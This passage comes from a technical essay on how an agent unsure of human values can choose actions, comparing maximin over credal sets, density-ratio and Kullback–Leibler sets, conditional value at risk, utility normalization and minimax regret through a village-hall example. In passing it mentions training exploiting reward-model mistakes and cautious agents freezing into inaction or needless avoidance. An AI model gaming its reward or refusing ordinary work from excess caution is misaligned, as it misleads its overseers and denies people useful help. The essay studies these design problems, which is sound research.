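So the experiment supports using a wide set if a designer fears that the prior badly underestimates the danger, and using the prior if the designer has reason to trust it. The test is small, with two arms, a few hypotheses and no lasting changes to the world. The catastrophe rates are also somewhat noisy. In the mostly safe setting, 1.5% of the Bayesian's runs ended in catastrophe, although only risky worlds have traps and they should make up 1% of the worlds there.

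The trap is also milder than what learning theorists usually call a trap, which is an action with irrevocable consequences. Here the agent loses 1,000 and carries on. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent whose first move sends it permanently to Heaven or to Hell. If the move that leads to Heaven in one environment leads to Hell in another, and vice versa, no policy can do well in both. According to the post, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act when traps are possible. Overhauling the hall would be an irrevocable trap if H3 is true, because the old interior is irreplaceable.

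### Does every option look catastrophic?

In a July 2024 LessWrong thread, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, Anthony DiGiovanni asked why some people reject imprecise probabilities. A commenter called Kaarel argued that H4-like trouble is unavoidable. A wide set is attractive because the agent needs to know much less about the probabilities. But Kaarel wrote that once the set is wide enough to offer this advantage, maximin just picks the least catastrophic of options that all "look completely catastrophic".

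Kaarel had a parallel objection to maximality, the rule DiGiovanni had asked about. Maximality permits an option unless some other option is better under every distribution in the set. Kaarel said that if the set is wide enough to be useful, basically everything becomes permissible. Kaarel also expected complete paralysis from any attempt to find actions that are unlikely to cause harm whatever the world is like, an idea Kaarel associated with davidad's and Yoshua Bengio's plans for safe AI. Kaarel acknowledged not having worked out an argument for these claims, and guessed that people who like infra-Bayesianism would have some response.

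In the village example, the objection fails with only H1, H2 and H3, because the agent makes a sensible, moderate choice at any share from 3.8% to 82%. The objection holds once H4 is included. No share then leads to the repair, and above 7.4% maximin recommends doing nothing while maximality permits all three options. Doing nothing looks acceptable only because the table measures every value relative to it.

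A lot depends on whether the list includes something like H4. An open-ended list will, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument nothing the villagers have ever done can rule it out. One remedy is to admit only hypotheses that are reasonably plausible. Sunstein discusses a similar condition by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who would apply maximin only to credible threats. Sunstein sees a puzzle in this, because anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability. The condition still seems worth having, since it requires much less than a full set of probabilities. An agent may be able to judge that H4 is far-fetched without knowing whether to give H3 a probability of 1% or 10%.

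There can also be too many credible threats. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other extremely bad hazards with known probabilities of up to 90%. It can eliminate any of them at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it will spend heavily on each possible catastrophe, but eliminating even one might leave no money for a hazard that is 90% likely to happen.

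DiGiovanni replied to Kaarel that it is "putting the cart before the horse" to shape our beliefs to fit our intuitions about how we should act. If the evidence doesn't favour one distribution over another, the inconvenience of admitting this isn't evidence for either. When Kaarel insisted that the results would be an utter disaster, DiGiovanni answered that this begs the question by presuming that someone in deep uncertainty has some sense of what to do. DiGiovanni agreed that it is strange and disturbing for nearly everything to be permissible, but blamed impartial longtermist consequentialism, which says we should aim for the best consequences for everyone over the very long term. On that view, we have to compare acts by effects we can hardly foresee.

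This is a good reply to anyone who would narrow a set just to get an answer. It does less to support the maximin rule, because DiGiovanni was defending imprecise beliefs and maximality, and an agent can keep its wide set and still reject a rule that lets H4 determine every choice. The reply is also weaker for ordinary decisions. We have fairly good intuitions about village halls, and if an agent concludes that it must never mend a leaking roof, its set or its rule is most likely wrong. The designer of an artificial agent has a further reason to care about the results, since the set is partly a design choice and the designer will face the consequences of what the agent does.

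### Sets too wide to learn

One might hope that evidence will eventually get rid of H3 and H4. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that for the widest sets it can't. An urn contains either only green marbles or one green marble in ten, and the agent has no idea which. Some philosophers hold that its probability for "all green" should then cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The agent draws a green marble and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, which turns a probability P into

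P / (0.1 + 0.9P).

This leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and every value in between is still the result of some starting value. The agent's interval is therefore unchanged. Rinard points out that it would still be unchanged after four billion green marbles in a row, when any sensible person would be confident that the urn is all green.

Leaving out the two endpoints doesn't help. Each green marble multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten, but however many are drawn, the set contains a distribution that started with a probability low enough for "all green" to remain unlikely. After ten green marbles, a distribution that started at one in a trillion has only reached about 1%. Rinard notes that the philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects the usual rule for updating sets, partly because of this problem.

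The full triangle has the same defect. It includes certainty in H3, so the worst case for the overhaul stays at −90 however many villagers ask for a modern hall. An agent can learn if it uses a contamination set with a share e below 100%, because no distribution in that set starts with more than e on H3. Suppose e is 10%, H4 is not on the list, and seven of the first ten villagers say they would like modern lighting. As before, 80% would say so under H1, 60% under H2 and 30% under H3. The highest probability of H3 in the set falls from 10% to about 0.5%, the worst case for the overhaul rises from −1.8 to about 7.5, and the agent switches from the repair to the overhaul.

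Now suppose H4 is back on the list and predicts the same answers about lighting as H1, since people can want better lights and still object to builders. The highest probability for H4 stays close to 10%, the worst case for the overhaul is about −2.5, and the agent does nothing. If H1 is true, more questions about lighting won't help. About 80% of the villagers will keep saying yes, which counts against H2 but not against H4, and the highest probability for H4 will rise to about 18%. Only a share of yes answers closer to the 60% that H2 predicts would rule out H4.

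A participant in *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* wondered whether an agent that takes the worst case over human values would see no point in researching them, because it expects the worst anyway. This is right for the full triangle. Suppose the agent could ask a question that reveals the true hypothesis and then act on the answer. Under H3 it would learn to leave the hall alone, which is worth 0, so the plan's worst case is no better than doing nothing. If asking reduces the payoff at all, the agent won't ask.

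With a share of 10%, the same plan has a worst case of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. If the agent doesn't ask, the best it can do is 3.95 from the repair, or 0 if H4 is on the list. So a moderately wide set gives the agent a strong reason to investigate, provided some question can distinguish the hypotheses it is worried about. Infra-Bayesian agents have another way to learn, because they can put ordinary probabilities on many different sets.

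An agent is sometimes right not to learn from past results. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an unknown process picks new payout probabilities before every pull, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm has been paying better, because past payouts don't help predict the next one and an adversary might be using them to mislead it. But people's values are usually stable enough for their past answers to help predict later ones, so an agent that treats those values like this process will be overcautious.

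Rinard also argues that the widest interval misrepresents ignorance. If we know that one urn contains only green marbles and know nothing about the contents of a second, we should be more confident of drawing green from the first. Every distribution in the set must then make green more likely from the first urn, so none can give green a probability of 1 for the second. Comparing the second urn with one that holds a million marbles, all but one of them green, also rules out values just below 1. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows nothing about the villagers should still exclude probabilities near 1 for H3.

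It is much harder to say where the interval should end instead. Rinard observes that any endpoints seem arbitrary, which was the original complaint about single probabilities. In the village example with H1, H2 and H3, an agent with a share of 3% overhauls the hall, while an agent with a share of 5% repairs it. Neither agent knows anything about the villagers that favours one figure over the other.

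## How the shape of the set limits an unlikely hypothesis

A share of 3% or 5% may be arbitrary, but the designer also chooses the set's shape. In the contamination set, even a hypothesis that the agent thinks absurd can receive the whole share e. Sets with other shapes tie a hypothesis's largest possible weight to its prior probability, meaning its probability under the best guess.

That only helps if the best guess gives H3 some weight. Suppose it now gives H3 a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest equally between H1 and H2. The overhaul then has an expected value of 7.90 and the repair 4.49. Write p̂ for the best guess and p for the prior probability of a single hypothesis. Four kinds of set give that hypothesis very different limits:

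- *Contamination set*: all mixtures (1 − e)p̂ + eq. The limit is (1 − e)p + e.
- *Density-ratio set*: all distributions that give no hypothesis more than 1/a times its prior probability, for some a between 0 and 1. The limit is p/a, or 1 if p/a is larger than 1.
- *Kullback–Leibler ball*: all distributions q with Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ) ≤ r, where r is the radius. The limit is the largest w for which w ln(w/p) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.
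- *Hull of a finite list*: all mixtures of the hypotheses on the list. The limit is 1.

| Prior probability | Contamination, e = 5% | Density ratio, a = 5% | Kullback–Leibler, r = 0.05 | Hull of a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% | 2.3% | 100% |
| One in a million | 5.0% | 0.002% | 0.64% | 100% |
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With the hull, the limit on an unlikely hypothesis does not depend on the prior, whether the list comes from a designer or from asking many people what they want. With the contamination set, a prior of 0.1% gives almost the same limit as a prior of zero. With the density-ratio set, the limit falls in proportion to the prior. The Kullback–Leibler ball is in between, since a prior a thousand times smaller reduces the limit by a factor of less than four.

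The top row shows the reverse pattern. The density-ratio set lets a hypothesis with even odds take all the weight, while the contamination set barely changes that hypothesis's weight. So switching from contamination to density ratios makes the agent less cautious about far-fetched hypotheses and more cautious about ordinary ones.

Suppose the agent gives H4, the hypothesis that the hall is a memorial, a prior of one in a million. With the widths in the table, adding H4 lowers the repair's worst-case value by 4.95 in the contamination set, by about 0.5 in the Kullback–Leibler ball and by about 0.002 in the density-ratio set. Only the agent with the contamination set changes its choice, from the repair to the overhaul.

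### Contamination and the Hurwicz rule

The worst-case values that the contamination set gave earlier all fit one formula. If μ is an option's expected value under the best guess and m its lowest value under any hypothesis on the list, then

V = (1 − e)μ + em.

The agent is therefore averaging expected value and plain maximin. At a share of 5%, giving H3 a prior of 0.1% barely changes the result, and the repair still beats the overhaul by 4.22 to 3.01.

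An obvious way to soften the rule is to count the best case too. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes a criterion that Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951, which gives a weight α to an option's lowest expected value over the set and 1 − α to its highest. If M is the option's highest value under any hypothesis, the rule for a contamination set becomes

V = (1 − e)μ + e(αm + (1 − α)M).

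With α at 0.5, the overhaul is worth 5.51 and the repair 4.37, and the overhaul is worth more whenever α is below about 0.74. There is some evidence that people aren't always as cautious as maximin implies. Hill notes that when there are ten possible colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the urn with the unknown mix.

The Hurwicz rule doesn't limit the weight of an unlikely hypothesis, though. It also lets one determine the choice through an extreme gain, not only an extreme loss. Somebody could suggest that the overhaul would make the village world famous and be worth 10,000. At α = ½ and a share of 5%, that raises the overhaul's value by about 250, and the agent would go ahead whatever the old interior is worth under H3 and H4.

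### Density ratios and conditional value at risk

The density-ratio set has a history in horse racing. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) describes the pari-mutuel model, in which a bookmaker makes a profit by multiplying the fair price of each bet by a constant above one. The marked-up price is the event's upper probability, and the constant corresponds to 1/a. Learning theorists use the same set to restrict an adversary. Kosoy and Pathak cite results showing that this restriction makes online learning, in which examples arrive one by one, as easy as learning from a random sample.

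To find an option's worst case, the opponent gives the worst hypothesis as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to one. Each hypothesis raised to the limit gets 1/a times its prior probability, so the hypotheses used account for a fraction a of the prior, counting only part of the last one if necessary. The worst-case value is therefore the option's average value over the worst fraction a of the prior, which financial economists call the conditional value at risk. More generally, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) reports a theorem that any measure of risk satisfying certain standard axioms equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

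At a = 5%, H3 can take at most 2%. For the overhaul the other 98% goes to H2, and for the repair it goes to H1:

- overhaul: 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 90 = 4.08
- repair: 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 1 = 3.90.

The agent chooses to overhaul the hall by a small margin. At a = 1%, H3 can have a probability of up to 10%. The overhaul then has a value of −3.6 and the repair 3.5, so the agent chooses the repair. It switches from the overhaul to the repair when a falls to just over 4.5%. Below about 0.125%, it does nothing.

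About half of the overhaul's fall from 7.90 to 4.08 comes from moving all of H1's weight to H2, which the agent considers just as likely as H1. This part of the fall doesn't depend on H3, so an agent that only wants protection from rare disasters may find it excessive.

The set limits the weight H3 can receive, but not the losses it can assign. If H3 assigned the overhaul a loss of 900, the overhaul's worst-case value at a = 5% would be about −12. But the damage is at most 1/a times what H3 would contribute to an ordinary expected value, or 20 times here. A contamination set has no such factor, because H3 could contribute nothing to the expectation and still receive the whole share. Value at risk, an older measure, errs in the opposite direction because it records only the boundary of the worst fraction. At 5% it gives the overhaul a value of 6, and would do so even if H3 assigned a loss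 of nine million.

The value of a is as arbitrary as the share e. Hill points out that, under the maximin rule, a larger set means greater aversion to uncertainty, so the set does not represent belief alone. A set built around a best guess at least separates the guess from the parameter that widens the set, although that parameter may reflect both a taste for caution and doubts about the guess.

### The Kullback–Leibler ball and the variance penalty

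In a small Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst case has a convenient approximation. We can write each distribution in the ball as qᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 + zᵢ), where zᵢ is the proportional change in the weight of hypothesis i. The weights must still sum to one, so Σᵢ p̂ᵢzᵢ = 0.

For small changes, (1 + z) ln(1 + z) is about z + z²/2, so the divergence is about half of Σᵢ p̂ᵢzᵢ². Staying in the ball therefore means keeping Σᵢ p̂ᵢzᵢ² at or below 2r. The option's expected value changes by Σᵢ p̂ᵢzᵢ(uᵢ − μ), where uᵢ is its value under hypothesis i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't fall below minus the square root of Σᵢ p̂ᵢzᵢ² times the variance of the uᵢ. The opponent reaches that limit by making each zᵢ proportional to μ − uᵢ, which gives

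V ≈ μ − √(2r × variance).

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proved this more carefully and derived the next term, which is r times the third central moment of the values, divided by three times their variance. This term is negative when an option has rare, large losses. The exact worst-case weights are proportional to p̂ᵢ exp(−θuᵢ), with θ chosen so that the distribution lies on the edge of the ball.

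Lam's extra term makes a large difference in the village. With r = 0.05, the variance formula values the overhaul at 6.74, but the exact worst case is 5.69. Adding Lam's term brings the estimate to 5.59. The variance formula is too high here because it holds only for small proportional changes in probability, and the opponent raises H3 from 0.1% to about 2.2%. For the repair, which has no large losses, the formula gives 4.33 and the exact worst case is 4.32. The agent prefers the overhaul until r reaches about 0.10.

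The square root also makes the radius easy to misjudge. To halve the penalty, a designer has to divide a small radius by four, whereas a contamination share only has to be halved. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives the same square-root growth for smooth divergences in general.

A related rule has no fixed radius and charges the opponent for moving away from the best guess. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, applied it to language models trained on human feedback. A reward model predicts which answers people will like, and training can exploit its mistakes. Developers sometimes train several reward models, which amounts to having several value hypotheses, and combine their scores. If the opponent pays β for each unit of divergence, the combined score is

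−β ln E[exp(−u/β)],

where E is the average over the reward models. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score, as in the hull of a list. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

So three rules that developers had treated as separate heuristics are versions of one formula. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance shortcut can be badly wrong when the scores aren't normally distributed. In their example, eight of ten models give an answer a high score and two give it a low one. With a small β, the shortcut scores the answer below the lowest of the ten scores, which no distribution over the models could produce. They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a few models provide very little information about the finer shape of the distribution. For heavy tails they suggest conditional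 value at risk, and a hypothesis like H3 gives the overhaul a heavy tail.

### Planning with conditional value at risk

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used conditional value at risk for an agent that infers rewards from demonstrations. They considered worst-case methods too conservative, and gave the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. But methods that simply maximise average reward seemed to them too bold. Their agent samples reward functions from its posterior and maximises

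λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk.

This is still a maximin rule over a credal set. If a hypothesis has probability p, the distributions in the set give it at most λp + (1 − λ)p/a and at least λp. So, unlike a plain density-ratio agent, an agent using this rule never ignores H1 altogether. In the village, with a = 1%, this agent would overhaul the hall if λ were above about 68%.

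The first test was a factory with ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very costly, especially for old machines. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and a = 1%, the agent never replaced parts when λ was 1. When λ was 0, it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered expected return and greatly improved the worst 1% of cases.

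In the second test, one demonstration on a grid suggested that red cells were worse than white ones but not how much worse. With λ at 0 and a = 5%, the agent took a short cut through a single red cell, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and a detour would cross more of them. A maximin method called LPAL avoided red cells. It was also designed to match how often the demonstrator had visited each colour, so it moved partly at random and didn't always finish quickly. Brown and colleagues' agent did much better than LPAL across the posterior, but they had no separate true reward function to test against, so the comparison assumes the posterior is right.

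Later work extends the approach to larger problems and to agents that learn as they act. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts it to gradient-based training. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a method that samples N reward models and improves the policy's average performance on the k worst of them, so k/N corresponds to a. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the conditional value at risk over a posterior on both the environment's dynamics and its rewards.

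These agents rebuild the set around each new posterior. If seven of the first ten villagers say they would like modern lighting, the probability of H3 falls from 0.1% to about 0.004%, and the highest probability that a density-ratio set with a = 5% allows for H3 falls from 2% to about 0.09%. A contamination set rebuilt around the same posterior would still allow H3 a probability of 5%, however many villagers answered. To learn from the answers, an agent with a contamination set has to update each member of its original set instead of rebuilding the set. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies sets around the posterior and also considers errors in the likelihood, which in the village is the agent's model of how people with given values answer questions.

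### The price of trusting the prior

This restraint depends on the prior being roughly right about unlikely hypotheses. If the prior gives H3 a probability of zero, so does every distribution in a density-ratio set. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the same is true of every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius. The agent then overhauls the hall, as it did when H3 was missing from its list.

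A prior that is far too low is nearly as bad. Suppose H3 should get 5% but the agent gives it one in a million. A density-ratio set can correct this only if a is 0.002% or less. At that setting, any other hypothesis with a prior of at least 0.002% can receive all the weight, so the set is again something like the hull of a list.

The slot machine experiment by Aryal and colleagues suggests how much error is tolerable. Judging by the regrets they reported, each pull of the trapped arm loses about 9.6 in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one, so the arm is worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world is below about 4%. The Bayesian agent that put this probability at 1% kept pulling. Leaving aside the value of exploring, a density-ratio agent with the same prior would have avoided the arm at any a below 25%. With a prior of one in a million, it would have needed an a below 0.0025%.

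*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested the problem for uncertainty about the world instead of values. Agents planned a car's route from a fixed dataset that covered ordinary cells well and the hazardous cell on the short route poorly. One agent applied conditional value at risk to a single estimated model. It was unsafe until it had enough observations of the hazard, because risk aversion didn't help while the model had no record of the danger. Another agent applied the same measure to a credal set for each cell. It avoided the short route before the data contained any crash, because the set was still wide, and kept avoiding it once the crash probability was known, because the risk was high.

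A designer can keep some protection against a bad prior by putting a small floor under the maximum probability that the set allows each hypothesis. Corsato and colleagues analyse pari-mutuel prices with a fixed amount added, because the price of a long shot is otherwise close to zero and may not cover the bookmaker's fixed costs. In a credal set, the designer can do this by mixing a density-ratio set with a contamination share c, so that a hypothesis with prior p can have a probability of up to (1 − c)p/a + c. Reversing the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence has a similar effect. A ball of radius 0.05 then allows a hypothesis with a prior of zero to have a probability of up to 4.9%.

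But a floor has to be fairly high to be useful. Suppose the best guess again splits all the probability between H1 and H2, and a is 5%. With a floor of 0.1%, H3 lowers the overhaul's value by only about 0.1, so the agent still overhauls the hall. With a floor of 2.5%, the overhaul is worth 3.6 and the repair 3.9, so the agent chooses the repair. If H4 is also on the list with a prior of zero, it can take the same 2.5%. The values then become 3.35 and 1.4, and the agent goes back to the overhaul. No shape can admit H3 and exclude H4 if they have the same prior.

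## Zero points, units and regret

The calculations so far use the numbers in the table as given, but some of those numbers are a matter of convention. A utility function represents the same preferences between options and gambles if we add a constant to all its values, which moves the zero point, or multiply them all by a positive number, which changes the unit. But the minimum across several utility functions can change if we do either to just one of them.

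Suppose an agent has to choose between X and Y and has no idea whether hypothesis A or hypothesis B is right.

| Option | A | B | B lowered by 20 | B raised by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | −17 | 23 |

With the original numbers, both options have a worst case of 0. Lowering all of B's numbers by 20 makes the worst cases −20 for X and −17 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. Raising them by 20 instead makes the worst cases 10 for X and 0 for Y, so it chooses X. Neither change reflects new information, and Y remains better than X by 3 under B. Yet the agent acts as if it were certain of B when B's numbers are all lower than A's, and as if it were certain of A when they are all higher.

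The same thing happens in the village. With the full triangle over H1, H2 and H3, which is the widest possible set, the agent leaves the hall alone. Keeping that set but adding 2 to all of H3's numbers gives worst cases of −88 for the overhaul, 1 for the repair and 0 for leaving the hall alone, so the agent repairs it. Adding 100 instead gives 6, 4 and 0, so the agent overhauls it.

For an agent with a single distribution, units matter but zero points don't, because adding a constant c to hypothesis i's values raises every option's expected value by the same amount, pᵢc. The LessWrong post *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* makes this point about weighted sums of utilities. With a credal set, zero points matter too, because the worst-case distribution can differ from one option to the next. Changing the units also changes how much contamination the agent tolerates. Dividing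 H3's numbers by ten raises the share at which it gives up the overhaul from 3.8% to 28%. A width of 5% therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the zero points and the units.

This problem also arises in training language models. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to a prompt, and only the difference between the two scores affects the fit. Reward models that fit equally well can therefore differ by a constant in all their scores for a prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the minimum across several such models "meaningless", and adds a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

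Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour need similar conventions. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) sets the weighted average reward over the actions in each state to zero and fixes the overall size of the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires all rewards to sum to one, and notes that one of its conditions would rescale under a different convention. These choices make the calculations well defined, but they are not evidence that a unit of reward under one hypothesis matters as much to people as a unit under another.

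### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest way to fix the zero points is to pick a reference option b and replace each value uᵢ(a) with uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b). Any constant added to uᵢ then cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in Inverse Reward Design and tried several reference points. The method assumes that the reference option is equally good under every hypothesis. That may be false even when the reference option is to do nothing, since villagers who want a modern hall may be miserable in the old one.

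The baseline scores zero under every hypothesis, so its worst case is zero however wide the set is. The worst case of every other option can only fall as the set widens. If the baseline is doing nothing, the agent acts only when some option beats inaction under every distribution in the set. The village table measures everything from leaving the hall alone, and this is why the full triangle leads to inaction. Other baselines lead to other choices:

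| Baseline | Worst case: overhaul | Repair | Leave alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | −90 | −1 | 0 | Leave alone |
| Repair | −89 | 0 | −5 | Repair |
| Overhaul | 0 | −6 | −10 | Overhaul |

With the full triangle, an agent chooses whichever option it uses as its baseline. If that baseline is the overhaul, the agent would choose the overhaul at every contamination share. A do-nothing baseline is therefore only as safe as doing nothing, which is reasonable for an irreplaceable interior but bad for a leaking roof. In offline reinforcement learning, the usual baseline is the policy that collected the data.

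Agents can also become too passive without an explicit baseline. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested cautious planners on a 12-by-12 grid while they were still learning the reward function from a human's answers. Planners that used the worst of 100 sampled rewards, or imposed a large penalty for variance, tended to stay near the start. Liampas calls this blindness to success, and points out that a large enough penalty could make an agent prefer a harmful action whose reward it is certain about. A milder variance penalty performed best. It lost a lot of reward at first, but none once the answers had almost settled what the human wanted.

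Subtraction can also lose information. *Poolwise* (2026) used reward models to select the best answers from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt didn't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the 454 selected answers, depending on the model. The new answers were rated 2.65 to 2.92, while the ones they replaced were rated 3.15 to 3.31. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the models' zero points, but these evidently carried some information about which prompts had good answers.

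A baseline also leaves the units unspecified. If we measure A and B from Y, X is worth 10 under A and −3 under B, so the agent chooses X as long as B's probability can't exceed 77%. If we multiply B's numbers by 100, the limit falls to about 3%.

### Scaling to a common range or variance

Most of the work on units comes from philosophers and economists who want to compare different people's utilities or the verdicts of different moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* reviews the proposals. Ted Lockhart suggested giving every moral theory the same maximum and minimum, which economists call the zero–one rule. The rule assumes that the stakes are equal under every hypothesis.

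In the village example, the zero–one rule gives each hypothesis's best option 1 and its worst option 0. The worst cases over H1, H2 and H3 are then 0 for the overhaul, 0.4 for the repair and 0 for leaving the hall alone, so the agent repairs the hall even with the full triangle. But if H4 is included, the repair's worst case is also 0 and all three options tie.

*Statistical normalization methods* argues that this rule favours theories that divide options into just two classes. Its example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The zero–one rule makes a lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. This would hold even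 if her credence in the second theory were 0.000001%. H4 is such a theory, because under it any building work is terrible and everything else is fine.

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli criticised the zero–one rule as arbitrary, and each mentioned an alternative. Sen's is equivalent to fixing the distance from the average option to the worst one, and Sepielli's to fixing the distance from the average option to the best one. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects both because they treat mirror-image theories differently. The LessWrong post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* favours a version of Sepielli's in which the average is the result of a random policy, but concedes that "random policy" isn't well defined.

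*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favors giving every theory the same variance across options. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the functions that give every option the same value form a line. A theory on that line has no influence on the choice, so the paper measures a theory's influence by its distance from the line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so equal influence means equal variance. Other distance measures give other rules, including the zero–one rule.

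If we score each option under each hypothesis by how many standard deviations it lies above or below that hypothesis's average, the worst scores over H1 to H4 are −1.41 for the overhaul, −0.71 for the repair and −1.40 for leaving the hall alone. The agent therefore repairs the hall even with H4 included. But this result depends on how we count the options. If we count leaving the hall alone as three options, one for each day the agent might announce it, the worst scores become −2.0 for the overhaul, −1.2 for the repair and −0.8 for leaving the hall alone, so the agent does nothing. *Statistical normalization methods* deals with this by weighting options by the decision-maker's prior probabilities for them. This requires good probabilities for options, even from an agent that adopted a credal set because it had none for values.

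Values can also be scaled either within each decision or across all the decisions an agent might face. Scaling within each decision is easier, but it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, and it can't account for a decision mattering more under one theory than under another. Scaling across all decisions avoids these problems but is hard to apply. Gustafsson also objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that variance scaling can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite sequence under every theory the agent believes possible.

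A more natural unit for the village might be money, or something else that the villagers value equally under every hypothesis. This would preserve real differences in stakes, but it would also give extreme hypotheses great influence again. *Statistical normalization methods* considers a theory that agrees with utilitarianism about the value of saving lives, but forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Even with a credence of 0.0001%, this theory almost always determines whether to lie. So a designer has to choose between a scale that allows H4 to have enormous stakes and one that shrinks H3's stakes even if they are real. Shrinking the stakes seems harder to justify for the villagers, who are real people with one set of preferences, than for moral theories.

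### Minimax regret

The rule of minimax regret replaces the fixed baseline with a different one for each hypothesis, namely the best option under that hypothesis. An option's largest regret is

R(a) = maxᵢ [max over b of uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a)],

and the agent chooses the option for which R(a) is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule, though he didn't endorse it. Constants cancel, as they do with a baseline, but no option automatically scores zero under every hypothesis.

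| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Largest regret, H1–H3 | Largest regret, H1–H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Repair | 6 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Leave alone | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With full uncertainty over H1, H2 and H3, maximin leaves the hall alone because the repair loses 1 under H3. Minimax regret also counts the 10 that the villagers would miss under H1, so it selects the repair. Adding H4 switches its choice to inaction. Minimax regret does resist weaker versions of H4, because a new hypothesis must put the loss from the repair above 10 to change the choice, whereas any loss is enough for maximin to select inaction.

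The improvement from using regret nearly disappears in narrower sets. Suppose the agent uses the contamination set around the original best guess and judges each option by its largest average regret over that set. With H1 to H3, it gives up the overhaul at a share of 4.0%, compared with 3.8% under maximin. With H4 on the list, it switches from the overhaul to doing nothing at 8.2% instead of 7.4%. Regret helps most when the set is so wide that the best guess has no effect under maximin.

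*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) compares the two rules for an investor who doesn't know an asset's average growth rate. Under the worst-case rule, the investor never invests, even if they think growth is more likely than decline. Regret measures how much worse the investor does than somebody who knows the true rate, so an unfavourable rate no longer dominates the decision just because nobody could do well under it. But the regret policy was designed for a rate that never changes. It adapted too closely to early returns and failed to adjust when the rate later changed.

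Minimax regret also depends on options that the agent doesn't choose. Suppose the agent could replace the hall with a new building, worth 100 under H1, 0 under H2 and −1,000 under H3. With H4 excluded, the largest regrets become 90 for the overhaul, 96 for the repair, 100 for leaving the hall alone and 1,000 for the new building. Adding the new building makes the agent switch from the repair to the overhaul, even though it doesn't choose the new building. Under maximin, a new option can't change the ranking of the old ones. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the related point that a small regret for one set of options generally doesn't guarantee a small regret for another, and doesn't imply that the agent has learned people's values accurately.

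Units also remain a problem. In the example with A and B, the largest regret is 3 for X and 10 for Y, so the agent chooses X. If we multiply B's numbers by ten, the agent chooses Y. The zero–one rule would fix the units, but it would also make every hypothesis's best option worth 1, so an option's regret would be 1 minus its value. With the full simplex, minimax regret and maximin would then always agree, and H4 would again produce a three-way tie.

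### Asking only the questions that matter

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses minimax regret to decide what to ask people. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. In the paper's version, the agent knows how actions lead to new states but has only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. A policy's largest regret is the most by which another policy could outperform it under any reward function within those bounds.

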